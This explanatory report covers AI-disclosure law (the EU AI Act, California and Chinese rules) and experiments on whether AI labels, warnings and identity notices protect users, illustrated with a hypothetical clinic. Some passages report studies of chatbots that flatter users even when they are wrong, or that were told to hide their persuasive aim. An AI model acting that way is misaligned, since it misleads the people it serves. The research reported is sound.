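A designer can use this table outside California as well, because a notice that follows it would usually meet the EU's timing rule.

For deepfakes and published text, Bontcheva and colleagues provide three free icons. One reads "AI generated", for content that AI made entirely, another reads "AI modified", for content that AI partly changed, and the third shows only "AI", so that a publisher can add its own text or a link to more detail. In user tests across several EU countries, people noticed and understood the versions with a written word better than those without. Publishers may design their own label, but its main element must be the letters "AI" or,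 where national law requires it, the equivalent abbreviation in the local language.

The label on a text belongs at the top or near the headline. A video label must appear at the beginning, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people join late or watch clips. An audio deepfake needs a short spoken statement at the start.

The Code states that these labels show where content came from, not whether people can trust it, so the leaflet needs a separate sentence telling patients to ring before changing a dose.

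#### How often to remind people

One clear notice at the start is usually enough for Article 50, but the Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice, companion chatbots, and systems whose users are children or in distress. It sets no interval for these reminders, partly because people stop noticing a banner that is always there. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

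California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are systems built to meet people's social needs over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly notify users that it isn't human. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is AI and that they should take a break. New York requires the three-hour reminder for users of any age.

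A reminder at fixed intervals is easy to enforce, but it suits long sessions better than habitual use. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every night may never see a three-hour reminder, although she may be more attached to the chatbot than someone who once spent a whole afternoon with it. A designer could also reach her by triggering the reminder after she has used the chatbot several days in a row, or when she writes to it as though it were a person.

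SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, so it shouldn't apply to the clinic's chat window. The clinic would still do well to repeat its notice when a conversation moves from opening hours to symptoms.

### What happens when people repost the content

A clinic can label a video correctly when it publishes it, but the label may be lost before most people see the video. Platforms often compress files and discard the metadata, and a screenshot copies the picture without the file's metadata. A notice in a chat window is also lost when a patient copies one answer into a message to his daughter.

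Two tests by journalists in autumn 2025 found that platforms often failed to label AI-made content. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on major platforms, and only about 30% received a label. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with provenance metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description, where viewers had to look for it. The second test used a single video, so it is weak evidence of how often each platform fails. Both tests predate Article 50, and results may have improved since.

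Article 50 puts little pressure on platforms. A platform that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Commission merely encourages it to keep marks and labels. However, the EU's separate law on digital services can require the largest platforms to deal with deceptive content. TikTok and X weren't listed as signatories of the Code in November.

The Code requires signatories to test whether their marks survive compression, cropping, screenshots and, for text, paraphrasing. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together in some way. Until then, a newspaper that wants to check a suspicious picture may have to try one company's detector after another.

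China gives platforms more of the work. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, companies that generate content must add visible labels in specified cases and put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must then look for the hidden label and show users one of three notices:

- that the content is AI-generated, if the metadata confirms it
- that it may be AI-generated, if there is no such metadata but the person who uploaded it declares that AI made it
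- that it is suspected of being AI-generated, if the platform finds other traces of AI

China's rules should help labels survive reposting, because platforms have to replace visible labels that have been lost. But platforms that must act on suspicion will sometimes label a human's work as AI, and they have to inspect every upload. The EU's approach avoids these problems, but more labels are lost.

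For now, the clinic shouldn't rely on platforms. It can put the "AI generated" icon inside the video frame, where compression won't remove it, and place the notice in the first line of each message instead of in the surrounding window. Someone can still crop out the icon or delete the line, but only on purpose.

### The clinic's system, output by output

The table shows how these rules apply to a clinic that uses a Claude-based system. The EU column assumes the clinic is in the EU, and the AB 3030 column assumes it is in California.

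| Output | EU AI Act | AB 3030 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about the tablets that a doctor has reviewed and sent | No visible label; watermark if 200 tokens or longer | Nothing if she read and reviewed it | Decision notice |
| Automatic answer about opening hours | Identity notice | Nothing | Identity notice |
| Automatic answer about a patient's symptoms | Identity notice, probably with reminders | Notice throughout the chat, and how to reach a human | Not allowed without review if it interprets his symptoms |
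| Leaflet on the website, reviewed by a doctor | No visible label if the clinic takes editorial responsibility; machine-readable marks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lifelike video of an invented doctor | Deepfake label, even after review; machine-readable marks | Nothing if it isn't about a particular patient | Nothing if it gives only general information and viewers can tell that the doctor isn't real |
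| Letter moving a patient down the waiting list | Decision notice from December 2027 if the system is in the Act's high-risk class | Notice if the letter discusses his health and no licensed professional reviewed it | Review and decision notice |
| Agent's email to a supplier | Statement that it is AI and whom it acts for | Nothing | Identity notice |

The clinic could write different notices for each country and each model, but staff would soon mix them up. Three standard texts cover most of the table:

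- For the chat window: "You are talking to an AI system, not a member of staff. To reach a person, call the front desk." It stays visible throughout, with the telephone number.
- For reviewed replies and decisions: "AI helped prepare this message. Dr Lewis checked it against your record." The software inserts her name only after she has opened the record and approved the final text.
- For the agent's emails: "I am an AI system writing on behalf of Hill Street Clinic."

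The leaflet needs the name and contact details of whoever is responsible for it, and the video needs the icon. If someone uses AI to edit a text after the doctor has reviewed it, the software should remove her name and send the text back to her.

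## Testing whether labels protect users

The clinic's notices tell patients when AI has written or helped write a message. Patients are safer only if a notice lowers their reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice.

Suppose people who see no label believe 70% of true statements and 50% of false ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. If a label cuts belief to 60% and 40%, people have become more sceptical, but the gap is still 20 points and they are no better at telling true from false. If another label cuts belief to 69% and 35%, the gap widens to 34 points.

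The gap would have to widen a lot at the clinic, because correct replies far outnumber wrong ones. As before, this example assumes that 2% of replies are wrong and that acting on one costs a patient $3,000. It also assumes that ignoring a correct reply costs a patient $500 and that patients act on the replies they believe.

| | Label that lowers all belief | Label that mostly lowers false belief |
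|---|---|---|
| Fall in patients acting on wrong replies | 10 points | 15 points |
| Harm prevented, per reply sent | $6 | $9 |
| Fall in patients acting on right replies | 10 points | 1 point |
| Harm caused, per reply sent | $49 | $4.90 |

On these invented figures, the label that lowers belief in all advice, right or wrong, leaves patients about $43 worse off per reply. With the same figures, a label has to reduce action on wrong advice by about eight points for every point it reduces action on right advice to break even.

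Few experiments can show whether a label does this, because most of them showed people only misleading content or only accurate content.

### An experiment with both true and false claims

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 adults in the EU and the US and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half the claims were true and half were false, and each half had six posts with AI-generated images and six with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

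| Post | Effect of labelling on correct answers |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More correct answers (84.9% with a label on the image, 82.1% without) |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer correct answers |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer correct answers |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People seem to have taken an "AI-generated" label to mean that a claim was false, and a missing label to mean that it was true. This helped them judge false claims that came with AI images, but it misled them about true claims that came with AI images and about misinformation made without AI, such as a real photograph with a false caption.

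To see whether people had become better judges overall, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

**d′ = z(H) − z(FA)**

The score is z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims that a person calls true, FA is the share of false claims that she calls true, and z converts each share into standard deviations. Someone who guesses scores zero. The measure suits this question because someone who becomes equally suspicious of everything keeps roughly the same score. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards "true" or "false", that is a drop from about 59% correct to 58%. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels do harm, but it does count against the expectation that they help.

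People still followed the labels on the AI images when those labels were wrong. Wrong and missing labels are common. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of four large platforms, which labelled only 61% of test uploads carrying standard AI marks and only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified. A reader who takes a missing label as a sign that content isn't AI-generated will often be mistaken.

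Participants' own accounts of the labels were unreliable. Among those who had seen only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images. Three quarters of participants wanted to see such labels on real platforms.

Results for text are less consistent. Altay and Gilardi found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* that readers doubted headlines with an AI label, even when they were true or written by a person, because readers assumed that AI had done all the writing. Unlike the image study, theirs found no extra trust in unlabelled items. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite a study in which labelling a mix of accurate and inaccurate articles had no significant effect on how accurate readers thought they were.

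The clinic shouldn't expect labels on doctors' letters to have effects of the same size as labels on social media posts, but they could have the same side effect. If the clinic labels its AI-drafted replies, patients may read the unlabelled ones less critically, even though doctors also make mistakes.

### Labels on persuasive messages

Several larger experiments tested whether people resist a message more when they know that AI wrote it.

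*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

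Two features of the study's design limit what we can conclude from it about protection. The label described the AI as an "expert", which is more flattering than anything the law requires. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages, so a label that made people resist them would not have protected anyone from a mistake.

Some studies did find that labels reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less convincing when told that AI had written them than when told that a human had, especially a human expert. But a labelling law adds a label where there was none, so the comparison that matters for policy is between arguments labelled as AI-written and arguments with no label. The survey also describes a study in which people who learned that advice came from AI rated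 its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

In the week before Article 50 began to apply, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran the closest test of an identity notice, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and varied only what they told participants about the chatbot.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
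|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card before the chat and a constant banner, both saying that AI generated the content | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The identity notice failed because people already knew that they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% knew this even without a notice. Of those who saw the notice, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it.

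Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do cut its influence roughly in half. The card with the instructions revealed which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue, and that its operators had told it to hide its goal. The experiment can't show which of these reduced its influence, and the order to hide the goal would make most people wary. A company that knew it had to publish its instructions would presumably leave that order out, so the effect might be smaller.

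The experiment also doesn't show that disclosing intent protects people from error. The chatbot was told to persuade with facts and evidence, and the experiment didn't measure whether people discounted its false statements more than its true ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a government using a chatbot to give people sound information would lose influence too. Still, the result suggests that if the clinic's chatbot has instructions to steer patients towards online appointments, telling them so is likely to be more useful than another reminder that it is AI.

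### Warning people about flattery

Chatbots often agree with their users, even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stayed above the conversation. Depending on the group, it was blank, said that the chatbot was AI and not human, warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, or gave that warning and added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

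The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to make amends, as people who saw no banner.

The explicit warnings may have helped a little, so "no effect" is slightly too strong, but the data exclude a large benefit. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to ignore any improvement smaller than 0.15 standard deviations, and to call a label ineffective only if the 95% interval ruled out anything larger. They tested two explicit warnings on two outcomes each, and only one of the four tests met this standard. The other three could not rule out improvements of 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations. Because everyone in the experiment talked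 to the flattering version, it also can't show how much influence there was for a warning to remove.

For product teams, the difference between users' opinions and their behaviour matters more than the exact size of the effect. A company that tested such a warning only by asking users how much they trusted the chatbot would have concluded that it worked.

### Deepfakes that still persuade after a warning

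A warning that a particular video is fake gives people a much stronger reason to ignore it than a general AI label does. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In two of them, people watched a fictional official apparently admit taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

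The second experiment is the most useful because some participants saw a deepfake and others saw a real recording of an actor reading the same script.

| Average guilt rating | No warning | "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | "This video has been flagged as a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

People who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise gave an average rating of −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the deepfake's influence. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still cited what the official said in it as a reason to think him guilty.

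The general warning comes closer to protecting people than most labels in this literature. It lowered the guilt rating by 1.41 for the deepfake and by 0.69 for the real recording, which widened the gap between the two ratings. But each group had only about 40 people, so the widening could easily be due to chance. When the researchers wrongly flagged the real confession as fake, belief in the man's guilt fell by 0.89, so a false alarm could help a guilty person.

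Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story, since the official was invented and they had little other information. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a different story in two experiments of 1,250 people each. A deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run, and a warning that the video was probably fake reduced the witness's influence without eliminating it. Even when the researchers also described her as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, she retained about half the influence that a respected doctor had without a warning.

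If people can't fully disregard a video they know is fake, the clinic can't expect them to disregard an error in a reply labelled "AI-generated" when such replies are usually right.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

The studies above mostly tested one kind of wording at a time. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels about origin with labels about harm in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with a misleading AI image.

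In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. In the second, the researchers built the labels from separate parts. Adding the words about AI lowered belief by 0.18 on average, and adding a statement that the image could mislead lowered it by 0.14. A label with both lowered it by 0.34 compared with no label. So a warning about harm didn't clearly reduce belief more than a statement of origin did.

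The labels differed more in their effect on behaviour. The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment, while "manipulated" and "false" both reduced it in the first. All the images were misleading, so neither experiment could measure how much a label would harm the makers of honest AI images.

Labels about harm are also hard to apply in practice because somebody has to know which content is harmful. A fact-checker can investigate a viral picture, but the clinic wouldn't send a reply it knew was wrong. The most it can do is label a type of reply in which mistakes are dangerous, for example with a line asking patients to call before they change a medicine.

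Such a line has an advantage over "AI wrote this", because a patient who rings to check correct advice loses only a few minutes, whereas one who ignores it may lose his treatment. Suppose the line makes half of all patients ring, each call takes a doctor five minutes, and she catches a third of the errors she hears about. The calls then cost $5 per reply sent and prevent $10 of harm, which is worthwhile if nobody has checked the reply. But having the doctor read the reply before it goes out costs $4 and prevents $20 of harm, so the label is a poor substitute for prior review.

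### The trust penalty

Labels also affect the people who use them. Schilke and Reimann, in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on what happens when someone admits to using AI, with supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds among the people and organisations that did so. Trust fell every time. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the experiments involved more than 5,000 people, and the falls included:

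- 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading
- 18% among investors whose firm disclosed AI in its advertisements
- 20% among clients of graphic designers

The effect persisted among people familiar with AI. It also persisted with gentler wording, such as a statement that AI had only helped with proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. The clinic's "Dr Lewis checked it" notice may therefore be true and useful without restoring all of the trust.

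A fall in trust isn't necessarily harmful. If students trusted AI grading more than it deserved, 16% less trust might be an improvement. The experiments measured trust in the person who disclosed using AI, not whether people made better decisions afterwards, so they provide little evidence on whether labels protect users.

These findings are more informative about incentives. A clinic that discloses its use of AI may look worse than a competitor that uses the same software and does not disclose it. Voluntary labelling therefore penalises honest businesses, which is a good argument for making notices compulsory. The penalty also appeared when disclosure was mandatory, but at least no business then gains by hiding its use of AI. Hiding it is also risky, because trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the use of AI.

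A label's effect also depends on how detailed it is. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, one line about AI or a full paragraph. The single line barely changed trust and subscriptions, while the paragraph lowered both. Yet about two thirds of the readers said they preferred the detailed version.

Readers could also spend tokens to see an article's source. They did this least often with no disclosure, more often with a one-line disclosure and most often with the paragraph-long one. This is one of the few findings where a label usefully changed what people did. However, the sample is small, and interest in the topic drove much of the checking. The experiment doesn't show whether checking helped readers spot errors.

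### Labels on medical advice

The best evidence on messages like the clinic's is a survey of patients at Duke University's health system in late 2023, reported in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). In the survey, 1,455 people rated replies to three invented messages: a request for a repeat prescription, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. AI had written some replies and doctors the others. Each reply came with a statement that AI had written it, a statement that the doctor had, or no statement. The statements were often deliberately false.

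People preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, whatever the label. They also felt more cared for, by 0.43 points. Replies scored 0.13 points lower when people were told that AI wrote them than when they were told that a doctor did, and 0.09 points lower than when no author was stated.

Disclosure reduced satisfaction but did not reverse the preference for AI-written replies. The survey found no sign that the effects of author and label depended on each other, so the two can be added. On that basis, an honestly labelled AI reply should score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labelled doctor's reply. When told that AI had written the reply, 78% of people were satisfied, compared with 82% when told that a doctor had, so a clinic that hides its use of AI to keep patients happy is being dishonest for a very small gain in satisfaction.

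Cavalier and colleagues found that patients preferred messages they thought came from their doctor, and suggest that patients may have the opposite of automation bias. Their survey can't establish this, because doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so participants had no dangerous errors to accept or reject. The results are also limited to replies written by GPT-3.5 and to volunteers from a patient panel, who were older and better educated than the panel members who didn't respond.

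Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that people rated AI replies 3.96 out of 5 and doctors' replies 3.05. They were most satisfied with the AI's answers about heart problems, but the doctors who judged the same system rated its answers about hormone disorders highest. The AI's replies were also nearly six times as long, and the doctors' replies may have been rated lower because they were short.

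The abstract of *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, quoted in Glessmer (2025), reports that participants rated AI answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers, but placed more trust in answers that carried a doctor's name. The label "doctor assisted by AI" brought no significant improvement.

Wording that patients like can also mislead them. In a follow-up to the Duke survey, 893 people ranked five disclosures. The favourite, ranked first by a third of them, named the doctor as the author and added that she had "the support of automated tools". If the software wrote the draft and the doctor approved it, that wording credits her with writing she didn't do. The clinic's own notice accurately says that she checked the message.

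#### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment on a similar warning, in which people read a misleading AI-written article. Telling them that generative AI can make errors did not by itself reduce the article's effect on their reasoning, but it made a later correction more effective. The warning and the correction together eliminated the effect.

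If this carries over to medical advice, a disclaimer is most useful when a clinic finds its mistakes and tells patients about them. If a clinic sends replies automatically and checks a sample on Friday, patients might accept a corrected dose more readily if a notice had warned them that replies could contain errors. A disclaimer does little to protect users if the company never corrects anything, though it may help the company defend itself legally.

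#### Repeated reminders

In both chatbot experiments, a constant banner that only identified the system as AI made no measurable difference. The banner was a continuous reminder, so this result counts against the idea that people are more easily influenced because they forget they are talking to an AI.

But each of those experiments lasted one short conversation, and neither tested a reminder repeated every few hours, as California requires for children who use companion chatbots. They also provide little evidence about teenagers who are attached to a chatbot even though they know it is software. For them, "take a break" may be the more useful half of California's reminder because it suggests something to do. The banner results don't prove that the reminder fails, but showing that it works would require a separate test.

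### What labels are for besides protection

A defender of labels can reply that most of these experiments measure the wrong thing, because people may be entitled to know that AI wrote a message even if they still believe all of it. The law similarly requires a shop to name its owner whether or not customers then buy less.

This reply is strong, and it covers several interests that experiments on attitudes to college athletes don't measure. One is honesty, since the clinic could easily correct a patient's false belief that his doctor wrote to him. Another is consent, because he may not want software to read his record and can't object if he doesn't know about it. A third is the ability to contest a decision, which matters most when the outcome is bad. A woman whose loan application fails can ask for a human to reconsider it only if she knows that a machine was involved.

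Cavalier and colleagues take this view of their own survey. They argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that doctors already have more power than patients and shouldn't add to it by hiding things. They also mention the objection that a bare notice means little to patients while a technical explanation would overwhelm them. The answer is to tell people what they can use: that AI was involved, who checked its work and how to reach that person.

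Honesty is also a reason to put labels in some places before others, because a notice is most informative where people would otherwise guess wrong. In the chatbot experiment, almost everyone already knew they were talking to AI. When Gallegos and colleagues gave readers a text without a label, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. In the Duke survey, people rated unlabelled replies much as they rated replies they believed were their doctor's. A notice is therefore more useful on a message sent under a doctor's name than in a chat window, but the EU requires one in the chat window and not on a reply that the doctor reviewed and sent.

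A company that offers a label as a safety measure can't rely on the reply. If a provider tells a regulator that users are safe because a banner warns them, the right way to test that claim is to look at what users do after reading the banner.

### A test protocol for a product team

The clinic, or more likely its software provider, can test a label before relying on it. The test below uses volunteers and invented cases because it would be wrong to send real patients incorrect medical advice as a test.

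A test of whether labels protect users should measure what people do. People who take blood pressure tablets would use a copy of the patient portal and, after each reply, choose whether to continue, change or stop the tablets, or to call the clinic. They would earn a bonus for decisions that would have been safe, and would have to wait a few minutes for each call so that they don't call every time. Questions about trust and satisfaction can come at the end, but the answers should not decide the result.

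The test should include both right and wrong replies, with the wrong ones copied from mistakes the system has actually made, including omissions. Researchers should randomly assign people to see no label, the planned label or an alternative, such as the line about calling before a change of medicine. Another group should get no reply, because some people would stop their tablets anyway. The test should also include some unlabelled replies from doctors, a few of them wrong, to find out whether labelling the AI's replies makes people trust unlabelled ones too much.

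**3. The team decides in advance which effects are too small to matter.** A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a label has no effect. If half of the people in each group act on a wrong reply, a test with 100 people per group has a 90% interval that extends about 12 points either side of the measured difference. A test shows that a label makes no meaningful difference only if the whole interval lies within limits the team set beforehand, called an equivalence bound. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set theirs at 3.7 points in either direction, and their interval for the identity notice ran from −1.97 to 2.08, so they could conclude that any effect was small. For a bound of 5 points, the clinic's provider would need about 1,700 people per group. The bound for right replies should be tighter, since losing a point there matters about eight times as much.

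People may read a label carefully once and never again, much as Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of prompts. A label that works only on the first day should count as a failure, so the test should run for several weeks. It should include one wrong reply among the first few messages and another after about fifty correct ones, and the order of the two errors should vary.

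**5. Honesty needs a separate test.** Testers can ask people afterwards who wrote the reply, who checked it and how they could reach a person. The answers should be compared with those of the group without a label, because memory is unreliable. In the chatbot experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no notice remembered seeing one.

The decision then depends on both the results and the costs given at the beginning of this section. Suppose that without a label, 60% of people act on wrong replies and 90% act on right ones.

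| Result with the label | Harm prevented per reply | Harm caused per reply | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% act on wrong replies, 90% on right ones | $0.60 | None | Keep it as an honest notice if people understood it, but don't count it as a safeguard |
| 45% act on wrong replies, 80% on right ones | $9 | $49 | Change the wording, because it makes people distrust good advice |
| 30% act on wrong replies, 89% on right ones | $18 | $4.90 | Use it, and test it again when the drafts or the patients change |

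Even with the label in the last row, 30% of people still act on wrong advice. The clinic should therefore test this label on replies that have passed a doctor's review, because any errors left are ones she missed, and patients will probably find them harder to spot too.
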